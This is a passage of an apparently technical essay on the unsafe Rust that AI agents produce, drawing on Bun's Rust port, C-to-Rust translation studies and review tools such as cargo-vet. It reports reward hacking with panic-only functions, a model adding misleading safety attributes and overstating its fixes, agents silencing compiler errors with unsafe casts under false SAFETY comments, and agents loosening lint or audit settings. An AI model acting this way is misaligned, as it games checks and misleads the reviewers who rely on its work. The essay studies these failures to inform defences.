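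Critics objected that the port multiplied unsafe code that nobody had read. In *Bun Rust rewrite*, a Hacker News discussion of the Miri report, a commenter wrote that the Zig version was at least "hand-written", whereas the Rust version was just as unsafe and "has had no eyeballs on it". This is overstated, since Sumner did read part of the Rust code. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with the Bun team, is hardly neutral, but he makes a better argument in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch faults in a million new lines when it had missed so many in the Zig version. He also disputes Sumner's statement that the team fuzzed the Zig version, because the team had told Zig's developers that it didn't fuzz anything. Neither man has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

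Defenders replied that the port only revealed unsafe code that was already there. In the Zig version, any line could corrupt memory, and no keyword marked the risky ones. A commenter in *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged* wrote that `unsafe` in the Rust version is "merely documenting pre-existing behavior in the original". On this view, the 13,000 `unsafe` keywords give Bun's developers a list of places to inspect, which they never had before.

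One of the regressions supports the defenders. On macOS and Linux, the team had compiled the Zig version without array index checks. The port copied an old mistake that let the code go one position past the end of an array, and real projects began to trigger it because the port also set a limit too low. Without index checks, the program could have overwritten other memory. The Rust version stopped with an error, and the team fixed the bug.

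The port documented old dangers, but it also added new ones. Its aliasing faults caused undefined behaviour in 23 places where, as far as anyone has shown, the Zig original had none. More may remain in functions that nobody has searched, because Rust's rules for references are stricter than Zig's.

Whether the trusted computing base became smaller depends on whether one counts marked lines or the files that contain them. For memory safety, the base used to include all 535,496 lines of Zig. The Rust lines marked unsafe amount to only 5% of that, but the files that contain them total roughly 400,000 lines, so a reviewer who works module by module has about three-quarters as much to read as before. If the team follows the audit's plan and cuts the unsafe sites to 4,000, the number of files to read should fall too, and the defenders' case will become much stronger. Either way, the base includes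 Bun's C++ code, which is about a fifth of the project, and the large C and C++ libraries Bun uses.

The critics' argument about auditing is stronger. People had worked on the Zig code for five years and fixed the faults that users reported, and some of what they learned doesn't carry over to code with different rules. Two agents reviewed every line of the new version, but their main task was to compare it with the Zig original, so they would tend to approve a fault that the first agent had copied faithfully from the original. They also missed the unsound `PathString` and at least 19 regressions. Nobody has published the share of faults they caught, and without that figure their work can't be counted towards r, the number of trusted lines that reviewers can audit.

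Users have mostly reported that the Rust version behaves better. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, tested both versions by repeatedly reading the same file from online storage. The last Zig release passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 reads and eventually crashed, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 reads. A database fault that had left restored programs stuck also disappeared. These results are good evidence that the Rust version is more reliable, but weak evidence of how well it would resist attackers, who look for inputs that ordinary use never produces. Prisma adopted the Rust version before its stable release but still concluded that "the unsafe code needs auditing".

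## How much trusted code AI writes in other projects

Bun is a single program, translated under one person's rules, so other projects give a better idea of whether AI raises only the amount of new code (n in the backlog formula) or also the trusted share of that code (d).

The rise in n is hard to doubt. *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (Matsakis, 2026) quotes David Tolnay, an engineer at Meta, as saying that the company has written twice as much in-house Rust so far in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. Even if the unsafe share of that code had fallen by half, Meta would have added as much unsafe code in 2026 as in those nine years. Tolnay's figure doesn't separate AI-written code from the rest, but Matsakis, who helps design Rust, attributes the language's recent popularity partly to AI agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one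 GitHub engineer, backed by a team, drove most of a rewrite of the software that runs the company's Copilot agent. The rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months.

Totals like these don't determine d. The best measurements of d come from work on translating C into Rust, where researchers can give the same program to several systems and count the unsafe code in each result.

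### Translation by rule

c2rust, the usual point of comparison, rewrites C piece by piece according to fixed rules. *log sins of c*, a blog post, shows its version of a short loop that fills an array. The Rust loop performs the same steps in the same order and labels some of its numbers as C integers. That snippet needs no unsafe code. But C programs use pointers heavily, and c2rust turns them into raw pointers, which do need it.

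Liu and colleagues ran c2rust on C solutions to 104 programming-contest problems. It produced working translations of 100, more than any AI system they tested. But every file contained `unsafe` blocks, and 97.94% of the lines were inside them. The `unsafe` keyword therefore gives a reviewer no more guidance than the C code did, and the trusted base for memory safety is about as large as before.

### Translation by language models

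Language models leave much less unsafe code behind. The table includes results from *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, in which Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several fairly small models, including one they had trained for the task.

| Study | C code translated | Model or system | Unsafe code in the Rust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 104 contest problems | gpt-4o-mini | under 0.1% of lines, about 1% of files |
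| Tadesse and colleagues | 300 small programs | GPT-5.2 | 1.2% of lines |
| Feng and colleagues | 100 open-source projects | Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder | 0.1% to 3.4% of lines |
| Feng and colleagues | 15 Huawei projects | the same models | 0.8% to 2.6% of lines |
| Le-Anh and colleagues | 8 repositories of 11,000 to 84,000 lines | RustPrint with GPT-5.4 | 1.5% of files |
| Le-Anh and colleagues | the same repositories | Claude Code | 8.9% of files |

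(The 1.2% comes from dividing the unsafe lines by all the lines of Rust.)

These shares are not high compared with those in code written by people. In the 2020 data, about a quarter of the crates with any unsafe code had 20% or more unsafe statements. But there are several reasons not to treat the table as evidence that models write safer code than people.

Contest programs read input, calculate and print an answer, so they rarely need unsafe code in any language. In each of Liu and colleagues' three runs, only one working translation contained an unsafe block. The recurring one was a translation of a C program that kept its lookup tables in global variables, and the model copied that design.

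Many of the larger translations didn't work. Feng and colleagues' own model produced translations that compiled for 27 of the 100 open-source projects, and only five passed all their tests. Le-Anh and colleagues also tried two simpler AI systems. Neither produced a repository that compiled, yet 85% to 98% of the files those systems wrote had no unsafe blocks. Claude Code's translations all compiled, but they preserved only about half of the original features, according to an automated comparison of the documentation. An incomplete translation can look safer than a complete one because missing functions contain no unsafe code.

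Several of the models are also old. The version of gpt-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder are from 2024 or earlier. Newer models write working Rust far more often. When Tadesse and colleagues replaced gpt-4o-mini with GPT-5.2, the number of C programs translated correctly rose from 138 to 295 out of 300. More complete translations could contain either more or less unsafe code.

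The assignment also affects how much unsafe code a model writes. Tadesse and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same programs in three forms:

| What the model received | Unsafe lines | Share of all lines | Programs that passed their tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| C code | 342 | 1.2% | 296 of 300 |
| C code and a description of what it does | 48 | 0.2% | 295 of 300 |
| Description only | 14 | 0.06% | 286 of 300 |

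Compared with using C code alone, adding a description removed 86% of the unsafe lines, but one more program failed. Using only the description removed more unsafe lines, but ten more programs failed. The descriptions required extra model calls because a model wrote each one, tested it by turning it back into C, and corrected it if the new C program failed.

About half of Bun's files contained unsafe code, compared with 8.9% of files in the Claude Code translations. This difference supports the view that much of Bun's unsafe code came from the decision to keep the structure of the Zig original.

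### Why an agent might choose unsafe code

Agents usually write some code, run the compiler, read the errors and try again. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner considers compiler errors "a better feedback loop than a style guide". But Rust also offers a way to make some errors disappear without fixing them.

Suppose an agent writes this code to collect the text of several lines:

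```rust
let mut words: Vec<&str> = Vec::new();
for line in lines {            // each line owns its text
    words.push(line.trim());   // error: `line` does not live long enough
}
println!("{:?}", words);
```

`trim` returns a reference to text inside `line`, and the program frees `line` at the end of each pass through the loop. The list would therefore fill up with references to freed memory, so the compiler rejects the code. The proper fix is to let the list own copies of the text, by making it a `Vec<String>` and adding `line.trim().to_string()`. But this replacement for the rejected line also compiles:

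```rust
words.push(unsafe { &*(line.trim() as *const str) });
```

It turns the reference into a raw pointer and back, so the compiler can no longer track how long the text will last. (Putting `unsafe` around the original line would not help, because the compiler still checks ordinary references inside an `unsafe` block.) The program now reads freed memory, and whether a test catches this depends on whether something else has reused that memory. An agent whose only goals are to get the code to compile and pass the tests may have no reason to prefer the proper fix.

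Liu and colleagues state that models frequently use unsafe code to silence errors, but they didn't measure this. They credit their system's low rate of unsafe code to the repair advice it gives the model after an error. Yet the bare model, which got no advice, used unsafe code in 1.05% of files, compared with 1.19% for the full system. The bare model isn't a fair test of the theory either, because it made a single attempt and never saw an error to silence. A better test would be a model that sees the errors but gets no advice. Liu and colleagues built one, but their safety comparison covers only c2rust, the bare model and the full system.

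The evidence is better for the general problem of rewarding the wrong thing. Feng and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. When the score depended only on compiler errors, 97.9% of the translations compiled and none worked. The model had learned to write trivial functions, such as ones that only call `panic!`, which stops the program. When the score gave equal weight to compiler errors and to passing tests (or, where tests couldn't be run, similarity to a reference translation in Rust), 60.7% compiled and 43.5% worked.

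The model rewarded for compiling code exploited that reward, but it did so in safe Rust, with functions that always panic. Any reasonable test catches such a function, but a bad unsafe block can give the right answer in every test and still corrupt memory on another input. Tests may therefore discourage agents from writing empty functions without discouraging unsafe code. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

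The obvious remedy is to penalise unsafe code as well. RustPrint gives its agents a tool that detects unsafe code and requires them to revise any it finds. That may be why it left unsafe code in fewer files than Claude Code did, though RustPrint also plans and tests its translations differently.

In *LLM4C2Rust*, Bedell, Siavash and Moin (2026) tried a simpler version of this on seven standard Unix command-line programs. They let a model use unsafe code freely in a first draft, then gave it relevant documentation and told it to make the draft safer. Across the seven programs, the number of unsafe lines fell from 284 to 42 with GPT-4o and from 223 to 32 with GPT-4 Turbo. The starting counts were artificially high because the first instructions allowed unsafe code, and both models are now old. But the experiment shows that much of the unsafe code in the drafts was avoidable.

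A penalty can also train a model to write code that only looks safe. Another old model in the experiment, o3-mini, often added `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which makes the compiler reject unsafe code, to programs that still contained unsafe blocks. It also reported cutting raw pointer uses in the program `tail` from 29 to 14, but the number of unsafe lines rose slightly.

Bedell and colleagues call such reports hallucinations, but part of the mismatch probably comes from their method. They checked the models' pointer counts against certain compiler errors, and the main one appears only when an unsafe operation is outside an unsafe block. A pointer operation inside such a block produces no error, so the two counts measure different things. The count of unsafe lines, which came from a script, is more reliable. Since a text search can check how much unsafe code an agent has removed, a project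 shouldn't rely on the agent's own account.

### Agents and people on the same libraries

None of the translation studies compares agents' unsafe code with people's. *Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its agents wrote bindings, which are Rust wrappers that let programs use a C library without containing unsafe code of their own. The libraries were libgit2, which handles version control, and ffmpeg, which processes audio and video. People had already written bindings for both. Most of the agents ran Claude Opus 5.5, so the results are more current than those of most of the translation studies.

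| Bindings | Written by | Public functions | Unsafe | Unsafe by choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libgit2, from Crustify | agents | 2,663 | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| git2-rs | people | 2,719 | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| ffmpeg, from Crustify | agents | 2,637 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| ffmpeg-the-third | people | 2,222 | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| ffmpeg-next | people | 1,955 | 5.7% | 0.6% |

The last column excludes conversions between Rust types and C pointers, and functions that the agents' toolkit requires to be unsafe. By that measure the agents look worse on libgit2, but 35 of their 42 functions deal with settings shared by the whole program, and git2-rs marks those unsafe too. Overall, the agents' results differ little from the people's.

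A low count isn't necessarily good, either. Some of ffmpeg-next's safe functions accept a raw pointer and later dereference it, so a caller can cause undefined behaviour by passing an invalid address. The agents made the same kind of mistake in their libgit2 bindings, where a safe function accepted invalid numbers as error types until a reviewing agent corrected it.

Unsafe blocks make up 16.6% of the agents' non-test code in the bindings. That is nearly five times the highest share of lines in the table of language-model translations, but a high share is expected because bindings mostly call C. Momeu and colleagues don't give the same figure for the human-written bindings. The agents wrote about 36,000 lines of non-test code, so roughly 6,000 were probably unsafe. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 30 hours to read the unsafe lines and 180 to read all the non-test code. The agents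 took about 111 hours, with one developer checking their work between stages.

Reviewing agents found and fixed ten soundness defects (ways for safe code to cause undefined behaviour) in the new bindings that agents had written. Momeu and colleagues then used the same kind of reviewers on git2-rs, which people had maintained for years. The reviewers found 25 such defects in 19 of its 64 source files, and demonstrated each one with a program that triggered it. This review took 1.4 hours and cost $44.

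This result undermines the assumption that trusted code is reliable because people wrote it and have used it for years. It doesn't prove that the agents' bindings are sounder, because the reviewers were looking for faults that the agents' toolkit was designed to prevent, and the number of defects they missed in either library is unknown. The models had also probably seen git2-rs during training, so they may have benefited from its developers' work.

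Bindings and translations both start from existing C code, which determines much of their design. An agent writing a new Rust program has more choices, including whether to reuse a library's unsafe code or write its own. None of the six studies measured what agents choose, so it is uncertain whether they use more unsafe code than people do in new programs.

### When a translation shrinks the base

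AI-written Rust that replaces an old C library should be compared with the original C, where every line is trusted for memory safety. Critics tend to compare it with careful human-written Rust instead. The think tank IFP cites estimates that memory errors cause around 70% of the vulnerabilities in such C code. It proposes The Great Refactor, a project that would use AI to move important open-source libraries to Rust.

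According to Google's *Scaling Memory Safety*, the company's security team used AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust to reduce the risk from memory errors. An image library is a sensible place to start because it often reads files from untrusted sources.

Google's team combined automated translation with differential fuzzing, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). A differential fuzzer gives the same inputs to the old and new versions and reports any difference in their behaviour. A translation full of `panic!` calls would fail on the first valid image. The method is weaker on unsafe code, because a block can read one byte too many, ignore it, and still produce the correct image. InfoQ reports that the Rust version matched the original's speed, but that AI translations still need human oversight.

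Some unsafe code is unavoidable in a replacement like this. If existing C programs are to keep using the library, they have to pass it raw pointers, and the Rust code has to follow them. The base can still shrink a great deal. Take a C library of 10,000 lines and assume that the Rust version is the same length, that each file is one module with private fields, and that files with unsafe code are of average length:

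| Version | Files with unsafe code | Lines to audit for memory safety | Hours at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original C | – | 10,000 | 50 |
| Rust from c2rust | 100% | 10,000 | 50 |
| Rust with Bun's share of unsafe files | 51% | 5,100 | 26 |
| Rust with Claude Code's share in the translation study | 8.9% | 890 | 4 |

The last row is optimistic because Claude Code left out many features. But even at Bun's share, reviewers would have about half as much code to read, though only when checking memory safety.

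Bindings make a C library safer to use but enlarge the trusted computing base, because the whole library stays in it and the wrapper adds unsafe code. A translation also enlarges the base while a program includes both versions, so the base shrinks only once the C code is removed.

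## Rules and review records that limit growth

A project can keep unsafe code written by agents out of its trusted computing base. The compiler can reject the code, an automatic check can block it, or a named person can refuse to approve it. In the backlog formula, these controls limit the amount of new trusted code but don't change r, the reviewers' capacity.

### What the compiler can refuse

A lint is an optional check that a project can turn on in the Rust compiler or in Clippy. The compiler's `unsafe_code` lint reports uses of unsafe code, and a project can set it to `deny` or `forbid`. Both make the build fail, but `deny` allows exceptions:

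```rust
#![deny(unsafe_code)]    // applies to the whole crate

#[allow(unsafe_code)]    // accepted under deny, an error under forbid
fn first(s: &[u8]) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *s.as_ptr() }
}
```

This crate compiles because the second attribute exempts `first`. If the top line used `forbid`, the exemption would be an error, according to the Rust Project's *forbid*. `forbid` suits a crate that needs no unsafe functions, while `deny` suits one that needs a few, since a search for `allow(unsafe_code)` finds every exception.

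Neither setting applies outside the crate that contains it. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) describes AI audits of 19 crates and of the Rust interfaces in the Linux kernel. In 191 of the 213 cases of undefined behaviour, calling code could trigger the fault without using unsafe code. Forbidding unsafe code in a program's own source would not have protected it from those 191.

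A `forbid` line in a downloaded crate offers even less protection. When Cargo compiles dependencies, it makes the compiler ignore their lints so that their warnings don't clutter the output. The Rust Project's *Lint Levels* explains that this weakens even `forbid`. A crate could therefore declare that it forbids unsafe code, contain some anyway, and still compile for everyone who downloads it.

Other lints permit unsafe code but control how programmers write it. Clippy's `undocumented_unsafe_blocks` (Rust Project, *undocumented unsafe blocks*) reports any unsafe block without a SAFETY comment directly above it, except for blocks that come from another crate's macros. Ojeda's 2024 patch, *rust: enable clippy::undocumented_unsafe_blocks lint*, proposed turning it on for the Rust code in Linux, where some blocks still had no comment. Another Clippy lint allows only one unsafe operation per block.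 Using the two together forces programmers to justify each operation separately (Klocwork, *RS.CLIPPY.MULTIPLE_UNSAFE_OPS_PER_BLOCK*).

Since the 2024 edition, the compiler also warns by default when an unsafe function performs an unsafe operation outside an explicit unsafe block. The Rust Project's *unsafe_op_in_unsafe_fn warning* explains that marking a function `unsafe` used to both warn callers and allow unsafe operations in its body, and that the second effect was too risky. Fixing the warning in the earlier function `at` would add an unsafe block without changing what the program does. Splitting long blocks also raises the count, so a project should turn these lints on before it limits the number of unsafe blocks.

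### Ratchets on the unsafe count

A ratchet is an automatic check that lets a count fall but blocks any change that raises it. It runs in continuous integration, the set of checks that a project applies to every proposed change. The *unsafe-budget* tool from cyberwitchery is a ratchet for Rust and Go that can compare the count with a stored baseline or enforce a fixed cap.

Suppose a program has 40 unsafe blocks of its own, and three contributors each propose a change to that version:

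| Proposed change | New count | Ratchet | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one block | 41 | Blocks it | Wait until someone has reviewed the block |
| Removes two blocks and adds one | 39 | Passes it | Wait until someone has reviewed the new block |
| Moves one block into a new dependency | 39 | Passes it | Wait until someone has audited the dependency |

The ratchet stops only the first change, which isn't necessarily the most dangerous. In the second, the two removed blocks may have been trivial and the new one very hard to check, but the ratchet allows the change because the count falls. The third leaves the same block in the finished program, along with whatever else the dependency contains. Counting dependencies too would give a total of at least 40, so the ratchet would still pass the change if the new crate contained no other unsafe code.

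Checking the changed lines works better for the second case. Google's Fuchsia operating system has a tool that flags every `unsafe` keyword on a new or modified line, no matter how many the author removed elsewhere. The tool skips the directory for third-party code, so it would miss the third change too.

A ratchet's baseline also has to go down when the number of unsafe blocks does. If it stays at 40 after the second change, the next contributor can add a block without setting off the check. There must be a way to raise the baseline too, because some fixes add unsafe code, as when the Bun team proposed marking an unsound constructor `unsafe`.

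How often a project uses that exception matters. pg_trickle (2026), an extension for the PostgreSQL database, keeps a file that records the number of lines containing `unsafe {` in each source file. A comment in it gives a command for updating the numbers "after a justified increase". The total rose from 309 on 11 May 2026 to 409 by 25 August, and the count for `shmem.rs` rose from 26 to 53. The file made this growth easy to see but didn't prevent it. The file doesn't show whether AI wrote the new code or who decided that the increases were justified.

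### Compulsory reviewers

Many large projects keep files that name the owners of each directory, and a change to that directory needs an owner's approval. Chromium's *unsafe Rust Guidelines*, an earlier policy of the project behind Google's Chrome browser, used this system for unsafe code. A special group of reviewers had to approve every new or modified unsafe block, and a project could send any file to that group through an entry in the directory's owners file. According to the guidelines, reviewers couldn't recheck every unsafe block whenever a crate changed, even though a change anywhere in the crate might break one.

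Chromium has since relaxed the rule for its own code. In June 2026, its policy strongly discouraged unsafe Rust but required no additional approval for it, on the grounds that even Rust with unsafe blocks is safer than C++. The code's ordinary owners review it with extra care. This is reasonable for a project that would otherwise use C++, but it removes a specialist from the process just as AI makes unsafe code easier to write.

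For outside crates, Chromium still wants a reviewer to look at every unsafe block, but doesn't expect them to spend more than a minute or two on each or to write down their reasoning. At that pace, reviewing 13,000 blocks, roughly the number in Bun, would take one person 217 to 433 hours. A minute or two is enough to notice an obviously bad block but seldom enough to check the whole module around it.

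Fuchsia's *Unsafe code in Rust* goes further and requires a specialist review. The project picks the reviewer at random, so authors can't choose a lenient one. If an unsafe block relies on safe code elsewhere, the author must also put a comment beside the safe code explaining what it must guarantee. In the earlier `ByteVec` example, such a comment next to `len` might have warned whoever added `grow`.

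Specialist review is much easier to sustain if unsafe code is confined to a few places. Chromium's build system rejects unsafe code unless a crate's build file contains `allow_unsafe = true`, and Chromium's *Rust Build Errors Guide* recommends adding that line only to a small crate with a safe interface. The compiler then keeps unsafe code out of the other crates, much as it does for drivers in Asterinas, so specialists have to review only the small crates, however much safe code a team adds elsewhere. This works only for memory safety, since the code that decides who may read which file could be in any crate.

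### Audit records for dependencies

Apart from Chromium's reviews of outside crates, these controls mostly cover a project's own code, and most of a program's unsafe code may be in its dependencies. The dependencies' developers may not have reviewed that code either. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, published before agents wrote much code, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) examined the ten latest updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four public repositories, including crates.io. They found that 52.5% of the updates had been only partly reviewed.

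Holley (2022) announced cargo-vet in *Securing our Rust supply chain with cargo-vet*. Mozilla had developed the tool because Firefox depended on almost 400 outside crates and Mozilla had no systematic way to audit them. cargo-vet keeps a file of audits in the project's repository, and its check fails if the project starts using a version that no audit covers. In one entry, Chromium records that George Burgess IV checked version 0.19.0 of the crate `addr2line` against two criteria, "safe-to-run" and "does-not-implement-crypto".

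In an example from ChromeOS's *cargo-vet*, two dependencies lack audits. Someone has already audited another version of one, so a reviewer needs to read only the differences between the versions, but the other has never been audited and must be read in full. The tool estimates the audit backlog at 849 lines. After the review, a command adds the new entry to the audit file.

How much an audit establishes depends on its criterion. "Safe-to-run" means roughly that the code isn't malicious. ChromeOS says that checking this requires no deep understanding of unsafe code, and it expects a reviewer to skim 1,000 lines in under five minutes. That is at least 12,000 lines an hour, or 60 times the speed assumed in the earlier estimates for Bun. "Safe-to-deploy" means that the crate won't introduce a serious vulnerability, so the reviewer has to look more closely at its logic and at least some of its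 unsafe code.

Fuchsia adds a scale for the risk of undefined behaviour, from 0 for a crate with no unsafe code to 4 for high risk. By default it accepts nothing above 2, the standard of an "average good crate", and security-critical crates must score 1 or lower. Only its specialist reviewers can grade a crate that contains unsafe code. Cargo Scan, a tool by Zoghbi and colleagues, works at a finer scale than any of these criteria. It stores a judgement on each risky operation in files that other auditors can reuse.

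Projects can also import each other's audits, so one person's review can serve several projects. Google has published its audits since 2023 (*Open sourcing our Rust crate audits*, 2023). Mozilla's *cargo-vet config file* for Firefox lists five sources of audits, including Google and the Bytecode Alliance, which develops software for running WebAssembly programs. tschneidereit (2024) proposed that Wasmtime, the Alliance's main program, import Google's combined audits so that it could reuse those reviews. ChromeOS doesn't automatically import audits from outside Google, because its security rules require a Google employee to review each crate.

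Coverage is far from complete, even at Mozilla. In April 2026 the Firefox file contained about 100 exemptions, which let a project use a particular version without an audit. Many were for versions that were several years old. The tool isn't widely used compared with Rust as a whole. Lib.rs' *cargo-vet* (2022) shows about 13,900 downloads a month in January 2026, and automatic builds probably account for many of those.

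cargo-crev, which is older, relies on individuals. Each reviewer signs reviews cryptographically and publishes them. Users choose which reviewers to trust, and through them the people those reviewers trust, in what crev-dev's *cargo-crev* calls a web of trust. At one point it had more than 900 reviews of more than 500 crates, according to a forum thread, *"Rust code reviews" web site for cargo-crev*. That is a small fraction of the 127,000 crates that the Rust Foundation counted in 2024. In dpc.pw's *llm reviews in cargo crev*, the tool's creator recalls losing enthusiasm around 2020 because developers had no time to review other people's code.

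AI has revived cargo-crev. Since version 0.27, the tool has accepted AI reviews, and a single command can have Claude Code review ten dependencies in turn. The agent prepares a script that a person can use to check and sign the results. Each review carries a label, so users who distrust AI reviews can ignore them. The creator makes the modest and plausible claim that a model can reliably check whether a published crate matches its public source and notice code that looks out of place. Subtle violations of a safety contract are harder to catch. cargo-vet doesn't seem to have a published position on AI reviews.

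### The arrayref attack

On 20 August 2026, someone published malicious versions of three Rust crates from their maintainer's account. The best known was `arrayref`, a small utility that many other packages use. Goregaokar (2026), writing for the Rust security team in *Supply chain attack on arrayref*, concluded that an attacker had probably compromised the maintainer's computer or password. The attacker had also withdrawn the most recent good versions, which would steer new projects towards the malicious one.

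The new version of `arrayref`, 0.3.10, depended on a crate called `proc-macro1`, whose build script downloaded a malicious program. (A build script is code Cargo runs while compiling a crate.) The name imitates `proc-macro2`, a very common crate. Wiz's *arrayref and other rust crates hijacked in supply chain attack* notes that this was `arrayref`'s first new dependency in ten years.

The Rust team deleted arrayref 0.3.10 after 86 minutes. By then users had downloaded it 2,285 times, less than 10% of the crate's downloads according to RustSec's *arrayref 0.3.10 was removed from crates.io due to a malicious dependency* (2026). Most users stayed on an older version because they had a lockfile, a file that records the exact versions a project uses.

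cargo-vet would have caught the attack in any project that had audited version 0.3.9 and checked the new version before building it. The old audit doesn't cover 0.3.10, and `proc-macro1` had no audit at all. A reviewer reading the differences would have seen a crate that had never needed a dependency suddenly acquire one published the same morning. Even a five-minute skim has a good chance of catching that. By contrast, counting unsafe blocks would probably have been useless, because safe Rust can download a file and run it.

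Cargo-vet has to run before the build for its review records to protect the developer's computer. If a developer updates a crate and compiles the project first, any build script in the crate will already have run on that computer by the time cargo-vet checks for a review.

The other gap comes from "wildcard" audits, which approve everything a particular account publishes between two dates. Mozilla's *cargo-vet audits file* has one for the crate `audio_thread_priority`, covering almost seven years of releases from Paul Adenot's account. A wildcard for the `arrayref` maintainer would have approved version 0.3.10. The check would still have failed on `proc-macro1`, which came from a different account, but it would have passed if the attacker had put the malicious code in `arrayref` itself.

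### When the author is an AI agent

The weakest of these controls against AI is the demand for a comment. The earlier section on translation showed an agent silencing a compiler error with an unsafe block that leads to reads of freed memory. Adding one line satisfies Clippy:

```rust
// SAFETY: `line` outlives `words`.
words.push(unsafe { &*(line.trim() as *const str) });
```

The comment is false, but Clippy checks only that a comment exists. Chromium's policy calls these comments "the main (and sometimes only) way for readers to reason about safety", so a false one could be worse than none if a hurried reviewer trusts it. When people wrote the comments, a careful explanation was some evidence that the author had thought about the contract. Models can produce a careful-sounding explanation for any block, so reviewers have to check it against the code.

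An agent with permission to edit every file can also change the rules. It could replace `forbid` with `deny`, add `allow_unsafe = true` to a build file, raise a ratchet's baseline with the project's own update command, or add an exemption to cargo-vet's settings. Each edit is small and might look like routine maintenance in a change of several thousand lines.

A fairly good solution to this problem is to keep the settings where the agent can't change them. The Rust compiler accepts the command-line option `-F unsafe-code`, which has the same effect as `forbid` and can't be overridden by any attribute in the source. If the project's continuous integration passes that option, and only a person can edit the integration settings, deleting the `forbid` line from the source doesn't lift the ban. Files that have to stay in the repository, such as baselines and audit records, can have human owners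 who must approve every change. These files should seldom change, so the owners will have little to read.

The volume of pull requests is harder to deal with. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, counted 1,281 open pull requests to the repository for the Rust compiler and standard library. The project had always had more people willing to write code than to review it, and AI made the imbalance worse. Nelson adds that a polished pull request no longer shows that someone put effort into it and understood it.

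The policy that five Rust teams adopted mostly limits incoming AI-generated contributions. Contributors must disclose AI-generated code, supply tests and find a reviewer who has agreed in advance to look at it. Other reviewers can refuse, and they may close an AI-generated pull request that has no volunteer reviewer. AI reviews can't replace human ones. The policy bars AI-generated changes to code that soundness depends on unless the author is already an expert in that area, and strongly discourages them even then.

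In the backlog formula, the volunteers' time limits n. This limit protects the trusted base but gives up some of the speed that AI offers, and like Linux's rules it depends on contributors being honest. Nelson accepts that parts of the policy are unenforceable, but argues that a clear rule still lets moderators act on what people do without guessing their intentions.

A reviewer is more likely to notice a strange unsafe block in a change of 100 lines than in one of 5,000, but fifty 100-line changes take as long to read as one 5,000-line change. A limit on the size of each change therefore needs a limit on the number of changes too. Separate reviewers help more than smaller changes do, particularly if the author can't choose them, but they add to r only if they have time that nobody was using before.

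It would take less work to have agents write less unsafe code in the first place. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published sample instructions that tell coding assistants to avoid `unsafe` blocks "unless absolutely necessary" and to justify any that remain. The advice is very easy to follow, but OpenSSF based it on expert opinion and published literature, and didn't test how much unsafe code it prevents. OpenSSF also warns that telling a model it is a security expert often fails to improve the code and can make it worse.

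The closest evidence is an experiment by Bedell and colleagues, in which GPT-4o removed most of the unsafe lines from its drafts when told to make them safer. A standing instruction to limit unsafe code would probably have a smaller effect, because GPT-4o had been allowed to use unsafe code freely in those drafts. Bun's porting guide restricted raw pointers, but the port still contained thousands of unsafe blocks. There is no second port made without that rule for comparison, so the number of unsafe blocks it prevented is unknown.

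## Testing and searching trusted code by machine

Rules and compulsory reviews can slow the growth of trusted code, but a team that wants to keep the speed of AI also has to raise r, the amount of trusted code it can examine. Machines can do some of the examining. Some tools run a program and monitor how it uses memory, others analyze every possible input, and language models read source code for faults much as a human reviewer does. A clean result is much stronger evidence of sound code from some of these tools than from others.

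### Watching a program run

The function below should return the first byte of a field in a 64-byte network packet, or nothing if the field doesn't fit.

```rust
fn first_byte(packet: &[u8; 64], start: u32, len: u32) -> Option<u8> {
    let end = start.wrapping_add(len);
    if len == 0 || end > 64 {
        return None;
    }
    // SAFETY: the field fits inside the packet, so start is below 64.
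    Some(unsafe { *packet.as_ptr().add(start as usize) })
}
```

`wrapping_add` starts again from zero when a sum exceeds the largest 32-bit number, 4,294,967,295. If `start` has that value and `len` is 1, `end` becomes 0, so the field seems to fit and the function reads memory about 4 GB beyond the packet. Ordinary tests don't reveal this, because the function returns the right byte for a 4-byte field at position 10 and correctly returns nothing for a 10-byte field at position 60.

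Miri, the tool that exposed the unsound `PathString` in Bun, is an interpreter. The Rust compiler normally translates a program into a simplified form called MIR and then into machine code, but Miri runs the MIR instructions directly. It records the size of each piece of memory, whether the program has freed it, which of its bytes hold a value, and which piece each pointer may use. It checks these records before every access, and if the access breaks a rule, it stops and reports the line. It also detects data races and the kind of aliasing fault that the port introduced into Bun.

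Miri checks only what happens during a run. It would pass `first_byte` on the two ordinary tests and report the fault immediately on a third test whose numbers wrap around.

Miri also stops at most calls to foreign functions, because it has no MIR for code written in C. Its developers have written substitutes for some common system functions, but not for the average C library. This is a serious gap for a program like Bun, which relies heavily on C and C++.

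AddressSanitizer covers some of that gap. It makes the compiler add a check before each memory access, surround each piece of memory with a forbidden zone, and keep freed memory off limits for a while. The program still runs as machine code, at perhaps half its usual speed. C code compiled the same way gets the same checks. But AddressSanitizer doesn't detect violations of aliasing rules or reads of uninitialised memory, and it can also miss an access that skips past the forbidden zone and lands in another valid piece of memory.

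Neither tool generates inputs, so programmers often combine AddressSanitizer with a fuzzer. The fuzzer creates inputs, keeps any that reach new parts of the code and varies them further. Random guessing would take a long time to find the fault in `first_byte`, because only about one pair of values in 66 million makes it read outside the packet. Real fuzzers are built to try extreme values, so they would probably find the fault much sooner.

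### Checking every input with Kani

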